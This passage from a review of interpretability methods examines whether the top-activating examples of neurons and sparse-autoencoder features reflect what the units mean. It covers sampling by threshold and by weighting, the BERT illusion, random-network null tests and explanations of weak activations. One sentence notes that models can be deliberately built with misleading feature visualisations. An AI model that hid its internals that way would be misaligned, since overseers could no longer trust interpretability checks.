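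Crowding matters because a slightly higher threshold then replaces many of the examples. Zhou and colleagues show that the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how one distribution differs from another, is infinite between the samples kept by a lower and a higher threshold, however close the two are. The divergence is infinite whenever the first distribution includes any inputs that the second excludes, even very few, so the samples may still be similar. *Total variation*, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap, is easier to interpret. Between two thresholds, it equals the share of the lower one's examples that the higher one drops. For the exponential tail, raising the threshold by 0.1 drops 9.5 percent.

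### Weighting instead of cutting

Zhou and colleagues propose giving every input a weight that grows smoothly with its activation:

q(x) ∝ p(x) exp(βs(x))

At β = 0 this is the original distribution *p*, and a larger β shifts it towards strong activations. Each extra unit of activation multiplies an input's weight by e^β. Among all distributions with the same average activation, this one has the smallest KL divergence from *p*, so a hard-threshold sample with that average can never be closer to *p*. Zhou and colleagues measure interpretability by closeness to *p*. This closeness shows how natural the images are as a set, which is related to, but not the same as, whether people can understand them.

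Weighting also makes the sample more stable. If activations are normal with a standard deviation of 1, a hard threshold of 3 gives an average activation of 3.28. Raising the threshold enough to increase that average by 0.1 drops about 30 percent of the examples. With exponential weighting, the same increase moves the distribution by 4 percent in total variation.

Zhou and colleagues tested both methods on a simple two-dimensional model. Points came from four round clusters. Each point's score depended only on its direction from the centre, and scores ranged from 0 to 8 with an average of 4. They compared the two methods at matched average scores of 5, 6 and 7. The last two columns show total variation.

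| Average score | Method | Share within 0.05 above the cut-off | Distance from original distribution | Change when the target rises by 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Hard threshold | 0.0103 | 0.2030 | 0.0168 |
| 5 | Weighting | 0.0101 | 0.1499 | 0.0126 |
| 6 | Hard threshold | 0.0140 | 0.4183 | 0.0319 |
| 6 | Weighting | 0.0104 | 0.3137 | 0.0147 |
| 7 | Hard threshold | 0.0186 | 0.6198 | 0.0346 |
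| 7 | Weighting | 0.0083 | 0.5095 | 0.0187 |

Weighting does better than a hard threshold on every measure, though the difference in crowding is tiny at an average score of 5. A hard threshold's distance from the original distribution equals the share of points it removes, so the three thresholds kept about 80, 58 and 38 percent of the points. These cut-offs are mild compared with a list of top examples, which may keep one firing in 50,000. The table confirms the direction of the effect but not its size for such a list.

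Exponential weighting requires the average of exp(βs) over all inputs to be finite. With an exponential tail of mean 1, the average is infinite once β reaches 1, and with a true power law it is infinite for any positive β. Zhou and colleagues reply that pixel values are bounded, so activations are too. That makes the average finite, but in a finite dataset with a long tail, a few examples can still take nearly all the weight. Among a million draws from the power law in the first table, the largest exceeds the second-largest by nearly 900 on average. A gap of that size gives the largest about 7,000 times the weight of the second even at β = 0.01. As β grows in any finite dataset, the weighted sample concentrates on the single strongest example, or on several if they tie, so weighting then has the same fault as a top-examples list in a more severe form.

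### The test on a vision model

Zhou and colleagues generate new images to avoid depending on a finite dataset. Their method, EnergyDPS, uses a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image in many small steps. At each step, EnergyDPS adjusts the image slightly to increase the feature's activation. They applied it to DINOv3, a vision model, using features from a transcoder trained on a million ImageNet images.

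The method was compared with two other ways of generating images. MACO, a form of activation maximisation, optimises an image directly, and DiffExplainer searches for a text prompt whose images activate the feature. Four people and two AI models rated sets of four images for 100 randomly chosen features, without knowing which method had produced the images. Scores ranged from 1 (no visible shared concept) to 4 (a very clear one). QualiCLIP is an automatic measure of image quality.

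| Method | Range of the four people's average scores | GPT-5.4 | Gemini-3-flash-lite | QualiCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EnergyDPS | 2.31–3.57 | 2.90 | 3.09 | 0.579 |
| MACO | 1.02–2.77 | 2.09 | 2.57 | 0.423 |
| DiffExplainer | 1.31–2.24 | 2.14 | 1.90 | 0.326 |

All six raters scored EnergyDPS highest, though one scored it only slightly above MACO (2.90 against 2.77). On NRQM, another automatic quality measure, EnergyDPS scored about the same as DiffExplainer (6.78 against 6.75). The raters' descriptions also agreed slightly more for EnergyDPS than for the other methods.

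These results make a good case for generating images with EnergyDPS, but they don't show that it explains features better than top examples do, because the ratings did not include images retrieved from the dataset. Zhou and colleagues also tuned each method to reach about the same activation as the four strongest ImageNet images, so the raters were looking at extreme cases throughout. For one feature, unguided images had an average activation of 0.001, while the guided sets averaged between 6 and 16. The guided images were further from the unguided ones at higher activations. The choice of diffusion model also matters. Switching to one trained only on faces lowered the QualiCLIP score from 0.579 to 0.479.

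For one feature, Zhou and colleagues generated images at a range of activation levels and put them in order. At the weaker levels, the images showed green, court-like surfaces and line markings, often with no clear ball. At the stronger levels, a tennis ball was consistently present, while the surroundings varied more. A researcher who saw only the images from the stronger levels would probably call it a tennis-ball feature and miss its weaker response to court-like surfaces.

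The case is suggestive, but it covers only one feature and the images are artificial. Generating a court may be the easiest way for the diffusion model to reach a moderate activation, even if most natural images at that level show something else. Examining real photographs from each activation level would show whether this is so.

### What a tail estimate can do

Researchers could compare features by fitting a generalized Pareto distribution to each feature's largest activations. SAE activations have no common scale, so a maximum of 40 for one feature and 8 for another are hard to compare directly. The shape parameter ξ does not depend on scale, and it indicates how quickly a feature's largest activations would grow with the size of the corpus.

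The threshold *u* must be high enough for the theory to apply but low enough to leave sufficient data for the fit. To choose it, Coles recommends plotting the average excess over *u* against *u*. Where the generalized Pareto distribution holds and ξ is below 1, the plot is a straight line with slope ξ/(1 − ξ). The line is flat for an exponential tail, rises for a power law and falls for a tail with a nearby upper limit.

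A fitted tail can also be used to extrapolate to values larger than any yet observed. *Accuracy estimation of neural networks by extreme value theory* (2025) does this for the errors of neural networks, which typically have a finite upper limit. Standard estimators often gave a value of ξ that implied no limit, so the paper derives an estimator that keeps ξ negative. It suggests that the largest 1 percent of errors is often a reasonable sample to fit.

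Extrapolations of this kind can be very uncertain. Coles fitted the 152 days with more than 30 mm of rain in a 48-year daily record from a site in south-west England. The fit gave an estimate of 0.184 for ξ and 106 mm for the level expected once in 100 years, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 82 to 186 mm.

An average SAE feature would give a similar amount of data. It fires about 3,800 times in ten million tokens, so the strongest 5 percent are 190 activations. If the estimate of ξ is zero, its standard error is about 1/√190, or 0.07, and the 95 percent interval runs from −0.14 to 0.14. Across that interval, the level that one firing is expected to exceed in a corpus a thousand times larger ranges from 6σ to 32σ above the threshold, even if σ is known exactly and the firings are independent.

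Extrapolation also assumes that the tail keeps the same shape beyond the activations observed so far. If a second pattern with a longer tail is too rare to appear in the current corpus, the fit will not account for it and the prediction will be too low. Even an accurate prediction would give only the size of future activations, not whether the next record will come from a tennis ball or a court.

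A tail estimate also cannot describe a feature's typical behaviour, because it uses only the values above the threshold. If the threshold is the 95th percentile, two features could have identical tails and differ completely in the other 95 percent of their firings.

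## Can top examples show a clear pattern that is not the unit's meaning?

The top examples of the A/B feature were unrepresentative, but they did show what the feature responds to most strongly. A worse failure is when top examples show a clear pattern that is not the unit's meaning. This can happen because the strongest inputs for almost any direction inside a language model share some pattern, even if the direction was picked at random. The pattern can also change completely when the researcher searches a different kind of text.

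### Neuron 221

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, ran into this problem while looking for meaningful neurons in BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. They ran 624,712 sentences through the model. The sentences came from four collections: questions posted on the website Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random subset of Wikipedia, and online novels. For each sentence they kept the vector of 768 numbers that BERT's final layer produces at a special token added to every input, which researchers often use as a summary of the sentence. Each of the 768 numbers is what they call a neuron. (These are not the MLP neurons described earlier, a difference that matters below.)

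In the Quora collection, the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 asked about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. In the question-answering passages, they opened with a date, such as "On 15 September 1940", and described a past event. In the novels, they described characters pulling a document out of a briefcase, a business card out of a pocket and a walkie-talkie out of a coat. Someone who saw only one of these lists could have labeled the neuron with confidence.

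To find out how common this was, annotators read sets of ten sentences and noted any property that several of them shared, such as a topic, a phrase or a similar length. They knew which collection a set came from, but not whether its sentences were top examples or chosen at random. Two annotators judged each set. The last column covers only the sets in which they found a pattern.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed | Average number of sentences in the pattern |
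|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top examples of a neuron | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% | 6.80 |
| Top examples of a random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% | 6.89 |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% | 5.05 |

The samples are small, but the gap between top examples and random sentences is much too large to be due to chance. The 95 percent intervals are about 61 to 91 percent for neurons and about 5 to 31 percent for random sentences. The results for neurons and random directions are indistinguishable, even though a random direction's weights are not learned in training. Across the four collections, the annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron.

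### Why the end of a direction looks coherent

Bolukbasi and colleagues propose three causes. One is that each collection covers only a narrow part of possible English and occupies its own region of BERT's vector space. A simple linear classifier could identify a sentence's collection from its vector with high accuracy. The Quora question furthest along a given direction is therefore a different sort of sentence from the one furthest along it in novels.

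That explains why the patterns differ, but not why there are patterns at all. They attribute the patterns themselves to the geometry of the space, in which similar sentences have nearby vectors. If one sentence is far out along some direction, its neighbours, which resemble it, are probably far out too.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose a collection has 1,000 topics with 200 sentences each. Along some direction, the topic averages follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the sentences within each topic vary around its average with a standard deviation of 0.5. Among 1,000 normal draws, the largest is typically about 3.2 and the second-largest about 2.9. About ten sentences would then have an activation above 4.14, with about 6.8 coming from the leading topic, 1.7 from the second, and fewer than 2 from the other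 998 combined. So about two-thirds of the top ten come from a topic that makes up a thousandth of the collection. If topic made no difference to the activation, the top ten would usually come from ten different topics.

This model applies to any direction we choose, though a different direction or collection would give a different leading topic. The pattern is clearer when the sentences within each topic cluster more tightly. If they varied as much as the topic averages do, the leading topic would supply only about three of the top ten.

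Bolukbasi and colleagues tested the idea on BERT by comparing the distances between a direction's top sentences with the distances from those sentences to their nearest neighbours in the whole space. They scored the overlap between the two sets of distances from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.026 for directions in which annotators had found a pattern and 0.010 for the others (p = 0.0004). The difference fits the prediction, but both averages are low, so clustering may not be the whole explanation.

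A few odd sentences also recur across neurons' top-ten lists. One Quora question about a Snoop Dogg lyric, full of nested quotation marks, is in the top ten for 56 neurons. The 1 percent of Quora questions that lie furthest from the rest account for 48 percent of all top-ten places. These outliers alone don't explain the illusion, which persisted when Bolukbasi and colleagues removed them, and even when they removed the most distant 10 percent.

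The third cause is that people readily see patterns. One annotator reported 40 patterns in 25 sets, while another reported 23 in 40. This cause probably contributes least, since the same annotators agreed on a pattern in only 14 percent of the random sets.

### Global, dataset-level and local concepts

Some directions in BERT do carry meaning, and Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three ways the model could represent a concept. A *global* concept becomes more common as one moves along a direction, whatever the starting point. A *dataset-level* concept does so only within the region that one kind of text occupies. A *local* concept is a cluster of similar sentences, with no direction along which it steadily increases. In the model of 1,000 topics, every topic is a local concept.

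They looked for the first two kinds by counting words. For each neuron, they sorted a collection's sentences into five equal bands by activation and checked whether a word's frequency rose or fell steadily across all five. This would happen by chance 1.7 percent of the time. Within a single collection, 23 to 30 percent of word-neuron pairs showed such a trend, but only 1.9 percent did in all four collections. That is still more than the 0.5 percent expected if the collections were unrelated, so some global directions seem to exist. But most of the trends in one collection don't hold across the others.

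This test uses sentences from the whole range of activations. The ten most activating sentences could not replace it, because a global concept can easily fail to show up in them. Most sentences involve several concepts, so the top ten may share a concept other than the one the direction tracks. A direction may also combine ten global concepts, in which case its top ten could contain one sentence for each and show no pattern. An incoherent list therefore doesn't prove that a unit is meaningless.

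### Comparing units with random directions

Before BERT, *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) compared the images that most strongly activated single units in image classifiers with those that most strongly activated random combinations of units. Both sets of images shared visible properties. For handwritten digits, the top images for one random combination shared a loop at the lower left, and those for another shared a rounded stroke at the top. The paper concluded that there was no distinction between single high-level units and random combinations. Its evidence was a few rows of images for readers to judge by eye, and it cautioned that such images do not explain a network's behaviour on other inputs.

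Bau, Zhou and colleagues quantified the comparison in *Network Dissection* (2017) and got a different answer. They used images in which people had outlined objects, parts of objects and materials. For each unit, they took the 0.5 percent of image locations with the highest activations and compared that area with the outlines of each concept. A unit counted as a detector for that concept if the shared area was more than 4 percent of the combined area. They then applied a random rotation to the 256 units in one layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier. The rotation replaces every unit with a mixture of all of them and loses no information, but it reduced the number of distinct concepts with a detector by 80 percent.

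The two results are compatible. A direction's top ten images can look coherent because one cluster happens to lie at its extreme end, even if the direction misses most other instances of the concept. Bau and colleagues' measure penalises those misses, which can't be seen from the top images alone.

Whether single units are more meaningful than mixtures of units also seems to depend on where they are in the network. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) repeated the rotation test on ResNet-50. Rotation reduced interpretability in the normal network, but not in a version modified to have no activation function at the tested layer. An activation function such as ReLU acts on each unit separately, which favors aligning concepts with units. BERT's 768 output numbers do not pass through one, so there is no obvious reason for them to be more meaningful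 than their mixtures. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) likewise found that single coordinates of the residual stream, the vector that each layer of a language model reads and adds to, were no more interpretable than random directions. SAE features scored higher than both, even on randomly chosen text.

The BERT results therefore don't show that MLP neurons and SAE features are no better than random directions, but studies of these units still need to make the comparison. If similar inputs have nearby vectors, a random direction will often have coherent top examples, and a researcher can only find out how often by checking some random directions.

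### Comparing trained networks with random ones

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights, which had learned nothing. They ran the automated interpretation pipeline on 100 features per SAE and scored the explanations by fuzzing. For the largest model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped. Random versions of the smallest model did relatively worse, which fits Bricken and colleagues' finding that scores separated trained from random one-layer models.

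Scores fell to near chance only in a control that gave each word a new random vector every time it appeared. This suggests that the pipeline was picking up individual words. A random network with fixed word vectors still treats a word in roughly the same way each time, so an SAE can find a feature for it. In one untrained network, a feature's three strongest examples all activate on "trainers", which means tennis club staff in one, medical "task trainers" in another and Asics shoes in the third. The pattern is real, but it comes from the text, and the network has learned nothing about trainers.

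The explainer can also infer a meaning from such a list that the examples don't support. Another feature from a random network had top examples containing Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark. The explainer described it as a feature for nouns that refer to people or entities with authority over something.

Heap and colleagues could tell the trained networks from the random ones with a different measure, the entropy of a feature's activation across tokens, which is low if the activation falls on one or two tokens and high if it is spread over many. Entropy tended to be low in the random networks, whereas it rose with depth in the trained ones. Tests for something more abstract than a repeated word also tend to show a difference. *Look, Listen and Learn* (2017) looked for units with a strong preference for one of 34 human actions in video and sound. The trained vision network had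 such units for 10 actions and the trained audio network for 11, while the random networks had them for 1 each. *SAEBench* (2025) found that SAEs from a trained language model scored only slightly higher on automated interpretation than SAEs from a random one. The trained model's SAEs did much better at sparse probing, which tests whether a few features are enough to predict a labelled concept.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model trained and randomised part of the SAE instead. In one version, each feature's decoder direction started at random and had to stay close to its starting point, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. GPT-4o-mini wrote explanations from up to 15 top examples per feature. These explanations had an average detection score of about 0.87, compared with 0.90 for ordinary SAEs.

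The gap is small, but those features are less random than they sound. Training can keep a direction at a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point and still move it to a cosine of 0.6 with an unrelated direction. The encoder, which determines when a feature fires, was also trained. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the encoder's directions at random values, only about 30 percent of features scored above 0.7. Some random projections of a trained model's vectors therefore give features with good explanations, but far from all do. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not as a rejection of SAEs.

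### The dead salmon

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and ran a standard analysis, which indicated that parts of the fish's brain responded to the emotions in the pictures. The analysis tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses "dead salmon" for any case where a full analysis returns an explanation for a system known to contain no relevant mechanism, and counts Heap and colleagues' result as one.

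The paper proposes that researchers test a finding against explicit alternatives. They choose a statistic that measures how good an explanation is, compute it for the real unit or network, and then repeat the whole procedure on *B* null versions, such as networks with random weights. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of null versions that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

Bolukbasi and colleagues' counts allow such a test for top examples, with "both annotators found a pattern" as the statistic and the 33 random directions as the null versions. Both annotators found a pattern for 27 of the directions, so a neuron with a pattern gets p = (27 + 1)/(33 + 1) = 0.82. The pattern is therefore almost no evidence that the neuron differs from a random direction. A more demanding statistic, such as how well the pattern predicts activations on new sentences, might give a much smaller p-value.

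The choice of null matters as much as the formula. *The Dead Salmons* trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict from BERT's internal vectors whether a film review was positive. Probes on every layer easily beat random guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights, because much of the information is already in the words. When the probes predicted parts of speech, only those on the middle layers did better than the random copies. Using a rotation of the layer as the null would instead test whether the individual units are special.

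Such tests take little compute by the field's standards. Twenty null versions are enough for a p-value below 0.05, and a rotation needs no retraining. The paper exempts exploratory work meant to generate hypotheses. Researchers can therefore read top examples for ideas about what a feature might do without testing against a null, but they need that test before publishing an idea as the feature's meaning.

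### When two kinds of text disagree

Vision researchers have also found that labels depend on the dataset. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, used Bau and colleagues' method to label 123 neurons in a scene classifier, once with images from the ADE20k dataset and once with Pascal images. For 60 of the neurons, the two labels were very different. Neuron 239 was labeled a pool-table detector with one dataset and a horse detector with the other. The datasets differ a lot in content, with dogs, for instance, appearing in 12 percent of Pascal images and 0.5 percent of ADE20k images. The choice of corpus can also change a feature's score and determines which features researchers can score at all, as *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) notes for SAEs.

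However, disagreement between datasets is not always a sign of error, since a feature may be specific to one domain. Searching English novels for the top examples of Bricken and colleagues' Arabic feature would turn up a few weak activations with little in common, but this would not count against the label "Arabic script". Bolukbasi and colleagues' dataset-level concepts are a milder case, since they have a real meaning within one kind of text.

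The activation values give a first indication of which case applies. A domain-specific SAE feature should barely activate outside its domain, so the second list would have much lower activations than the first. In BERT, the activation ranges of two collections' top tens overlapped in only 38 percent of comparisons. In the other 62 percent, every sentence on one list had a higher activation than every sentence on the other, so a search of both collections together would have returned only the higher list. This is a reason to compare activations as well as patterns, but a gap in activations doesn't establish which case applies, because one collection's leading topic can also be further out than another's in the model of 1,000 topics.

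A better test is whether the pattern predicts activations within its own domain. If neuron 221 tracks Quora questions about the meaning of songs, its activation should rise steadily as questions get closer to that description, and similarly worded questions about films or poems should activate it less. If the song questions are only a cluster that happens to lie at the end of the direction, there is no reason to expect a steady rise through the rest of the range.

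The neuron may also have several meanings, in which case both lists are right and each label is incomplete. Ramaswamy and colleagues checked for this. If a neuron detects both pool tables and horses, it should pass the threshold for both concepts in any dataset that contains both. But the label from one dataset usually scored below the threshold in the other, so multiple meanings do not explain most of the disagreements. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend explaining a model with images similar to the ones it was trained on.

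Researchers can also write new text instead of relying on a corpus. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature that the public database Neuronpedia labels as web development instructions. Text written to fit that label did not activate the feature at all, while text about the programming language Dart activated it strongly. The published label was too broad. *From Input to Output* (2026) places candidate tokens in short, fixed templates, so only the token changes. For one feature, the token that activated it most strongly was "endforeach", a programming keyword absent from the feature's listed examples. A similar test for neuron 221 would be to take a question about a song and rewrite it in the style of an encyclopedia.

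Sometimes a pattern in the top examples also appears in a second corpus. *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) studies a feature in Llama 3.1 8B that seems to signal hallucination, meaning statements that the model's source documents do not support. The feature's top examples in the SAE's pretraining corpus matched a description drawn from a specialised dataset. GPT-5 then used the description to predict activations on 24 held-out cases from the specialised dataset, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.67 with the true values. Only 8 of the 24 were top examples, so the test also covered weaker activations, though the sample is small.

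All of these tests assume that nobody is trying to fool the researcher, but *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) points out that people can deliberately build models with misleading feature visualisations. It adds that top examples give only correlational evidence about what activates a unit. Testing the unit on new text with controlled changes gives better evidence of what activates it, but cannot show that the model learned the unit or uses it. The "trainers" feature in the untrained network would probably respond to the word in any new sentence, and only a comparison with random networks would show that training did not produce the feature.

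## Do explanations from top examples fit weaker activations?

Explanations written from top examples usually fit a feature's weak activations less well than its strong ones. The gap is modest on average but varies a lot between features, and for some features, using top examples produces a better explanation even of the weak activations. How much this matters depends on how researchers want to use the explanation.

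### The same features explained from three samples

Paulo and colleagues made the most direct comparison. They took more than 500 SAE features from the language model Gemma 2 9B and had the explainer describe each feature from three samples: its top examples, a random sample of all the examples where it fired, and a fixed number of examples from each band of its activation distribution. They scored every explanation on their usual 200 passages. The feature fired on half of these, which were spread evenly across the tenths of its activation distribution.

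Besides fuzzing and detection, they used an *embedding* score. A small model turns the explanation and each passage into vectors. The score is the chance that a random activating passage is closer to the explanation than a random non-activating one. Guessing gives 0.5 on all three scores. The table shows medians across features.

| Source of the explanation | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
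| Top examples | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Random draw | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Fixed number from each band | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Explanation assigned at random | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

The medians differ by only a few points, but scores vary far more between individual features. The middle half of the explanations from top examples had fuzzing scores from 0.64 to 0.83. Showing the explainer 10 examples instead of 40 lowered the median fuzzing score from 0.76 to 0.73, and replacing the 70-billion-parameter explainer with an 8-billion-parameter one lowered it to 0.70. Using only top examples therefore lowers the median score about as much as cutting the number of examples from 40 to 10. On the embedding score, top examples did best. Explanations written from them tend to be shorter and more specific, which may make them easier to match with passages by overall meaning.

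These medians combine two opposite effects, which Paulo and colleagues show by plotting accuracy for each decile. Explanations from top examples were better at rejecting passages that did not activate the feature but worse at recognising passages that did, especially in the weakest deciles. Accuracy fell as activations weakened for all three kinds of explanation, but fastest for those from top examples.

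Since half of the test passages are non-activating, better accuracy on them can offset most of a loss on weak activations in the overall score. Suppose a broad explanation recognises 70 percent of activating passages and rejects 78 percent of non-activating ones, while a narrow explanation recognises 56 percent and rejects 88 percent. The broad one scores 0.74 and the narrow one 0.72. Someone searching ordinary text for the feature might still prefer the narrow one. The average feature is active in only about one 32-token passage in 80, so nearly all of the mistakes would be false alarms, and the narrow explanation would produce just over half as many of them as the broad one.

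Paulo and colleagues also describe two features for which the choice of sample made a large difference. For one of them, the explainer given the top examples wrote about buffers, things that separate or protect, as in physical barriers, chemistry or data processing. Given examples from the whole distribution, it added zones and cushions, as well as "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy". The broader explanation scored 0.95 on fuzzing and 0.93 on detection, while the narrower one scored 0.80 and 0.74. Some of the weaker activations evidently depended more on spelling than on meaning, as with "shuttled" in the Space Shuttle feature.

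For the other feature, the broad sample led to a poor explanation. The explainer wrote about prepositions, articles and words for possession or quantity, which scored 0.57 on fuzzing and 0.54 on detection, barely better than guessing. From the top examples it wrote about food, leftovers and eating, which scored 0.89 on both. Even if the scorer judged all 100 non-activating passages correctly, it had to recognise 78 of the 100 activating ones to reach 0.89, and at most ten of those came from the top decile. Most of the feature's weaker activations were therefore about food too, but the explainer missed this without the clearer examples, so a broad sample can represent a feature well and still be too hard to interpret.

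Looking only at strong activations seems to hurt explanations more in image classifiers. Oikarinen and Weng explain a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, fitted to its activations on all images. For the snow-and-dog neuron, the sum begins with 2.78 × snowmobile, 2.60 × ski and 1.97 × sled. They used such explanations to predict the activations of ResNet-50 neurons on 10,000 images not used in the fitting. The predictions had an average correlation of 0.38 with the true activations, compared with 0.19, 0.12 and 0.09 for three earlier methods that label neurons from their strongest responses. Sampling probably doesn't account for the whole gap, because a fitted explanation can also combine up to ten concepts.

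### How specific are weak activations?

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic found that explanations fitted stronger activations better than weaker ones. They divided the range between zero and each unit's maximum activation into 11 equal bands. A rater judged how well the examples in a band fitted the explanation suggested by the whole range, scoring 412 bands in all. The median score was 12 for bands from SAE features and 0 for bands from neurons, on a scale where the researchers considered anything above 8 quite interpretable.

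An explanation can also seem to fit low activations poorly because the test is faulty. Bricken and colleagues tested a feature that responds to DNA sequences, using an automatic rule that looks for strings of the letters A, T, C and G. Above an activation of 6, all ten random examples were DNA. At lower activations, the rule and the feature often disagreed, but when Bricken and colleagues read a sample of the disagreements, the feature was right in all but two. For example, the rule missed "TGG AGT" because of the space. The Arabic feature's drop from 98 percent to 25 percent is harder to explain this way, because Unicode identifies Arabic characters unambiguously.

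*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, using SAEs with up to 34 million features. Many of these features represented abstract ideas that no spelling rule could detect, so the team had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well text matched a feature's description. It rated about 1,000 activations for each of four features, which the team had chosen because they were easy to describe: the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, popular tourist attractions and transport infrastructure.

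The text consistently matched the description at high activations and matched it less well at lower ones, though it was often still related. For example, the Golden Gate Bridge feature fired weakly on similar bridges and other San Francisco landmarks, and the transport feature fired weakly on mechanics' instructions about which through-holes to use.

Templeton and colleagues suggest several possible reasons why weaker activations fit a feature's description less well. The model may use activation strength to represent confidence, or a feature may respond most to central examples of an idea and less to related ones. The description may be slightly wrong. The SAE may have failed to separate two features, or features whose directions are not quite perpendicular may interfere with each other.

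An imperfect direction would produce this pattern. Suppose the SAE's direction is tilted 20 degrees away from the property it should track, towards an unrelated property at right angles to that one. The feature then picks up cos 20° = 0.94 of the intended property's strength and sin 20° = 0.34 of the unrelated one's. When the unrelated property is present at full strength, it produces a weak activation, about a third as strong as the intended property would. The top examples would show only the intended property. The weak activations would reflect a property strongly present in the model rather than noise, but an explanation based on the top examples would mislabel it.

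*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, an online critique, objects to naming features after their strongest examples. It estimates by eye from the published chart that under 10 percent of the Golden Gate Bridge feature's activations are about the bridge, and that the median activation is unrelated to it. It also notes that Anthropic's feature browser shows examples from evenly spaced bands of activation strength instead of deciles, without indicating how few activations fall in the upper bands.

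The A/B feature, whose rare pattern B has the longer tail, shows how much this can hide. If its 100,000 firings have a maximum of 22, about what we would expect, then 11 evenly spaced bands are each 2 units wide.

| Activation | Expected firings | Share that are pattern B |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 86,088 | 0.6% |
| 2–4 | 11,835 | 2% |
| 4–6 | 1,696 | 8% |
| 6–8 | 278 | 24% |
| 8–10 | 63 | 54% |
| 10–22 (six bands) | 40 | 89% |

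B is the majority in seven of the 11 bands. Someone who reads the same number of examples from each band will see B about 60 percent of the time, although it makes up only 1 percent of firings. Someone who reads 40 examples spread evenly over the deciles will see B at its true rate on average, but about two-thirds of such samples will not include it at all. Both readers sample the whole range, so either could truthfully claim to have looked beyond the top examples. The critique's remedy is to print each band's share of activations next to its examples.

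### What image models show below the top

La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, explained each part of a neuron's activation range separately. Their method extends that of Bau and colleagues, which compares a neuron's strongest responses with concepts outlined in images. They used a clustering algorithm to divide each neuron's nonzero activations into five bands. For each band, they searched for the combination of three concepts, such as "black or blue or sky", that best overlapped the image regions where the neuron's activation was in that band.

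Many of the weakest bands got vague labels made up largely of colours. To interpret these labels, La Rosa and colleagues ran the method on untrained networks, where every band got such labels. They concluded that the search defaults to them when activations are effectively random, and called bands with such labels unspecialised. The table gives the share of unspecialised bands among 128 neurons in each of two trained networks, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-161. Only the ResNet-18 neurons pass through a ReLU, which prevents negative activations.

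| Network | Lowest band | Second | Third | Fourth | Highest band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 93% | 37% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| DenseNet-161 | 5% | 60% | 95% | 30% | 5% |

In both networks, the activations near zero are the ones without a specific meaning. In DenseNet-161 these lie in the middle of the range, because its activations run from negative to positive. This supports ignoring very weak activations, but not looking only at the strongest ones. In ResNet-18, nearly all neurons had a specific label in their third band, and well over half had one in their second.

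The labels in the middle bands often differed from those at the top. Some neurons became steadily more specific as activation rose, such as one that responded to streets in general at lower levels and to streets in particular settings at higher ones. Lower activations also tended to come from the surroundings of the object that produced the highest ones, as when the tennis-ball feature responded to tennis courts. Other neurons had unrelated labels at different levels, such as one whose labels included windmills, closets and amusement parks.

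La Rosa and colleagues judged that about 85 percent of the neurons responded to unrelated concepts across their activation range. An earlier study that looked only at the highest activations found 31 percent. The two figures are not fully comparable, because five labels give more chances for a mismatch than one. La Rosa and colleagues also caution that such judgements are subjective. The other 15 percent or so of neurons had related labels across the whole range, so their top examples would have been a fair guide to their weaker activations.

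Moderate activations can also reveal a shortcut that isn't visible in the strongest ones. In *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations*, O'Mahony and colleagues trained a small classifier to distinguish squares, ovals and hearts. In 40 percent of the training images, they put squares on the left, ovals in the middle and hearts on the right. They positioned shapes randomly in the rest, so the pattern held in about 60 percent of images overall. They then ranked images by the classifier's output for "square".

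The six highest-ranked images were all large squares, with no preference for the left. Six images with outputs near zero included three ovals or hearts, all on the left. The classifier had apparently learned to treat a left-hand position as weak evidence for a square. If an activation combines the concept with everything else that adds to it, the top images should show some of those other features. The one they shared was large size, perhaps because size raised this output more than position did.

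Two standard photo datasets, on which classifiers tend to learn shortcuts, provide stronger evidence than the twelve illustrative images. In Waterbirds, most water birds appear against water and most land birds against land. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blonde hair, and blonde men make up less than 1 percent of the training images.

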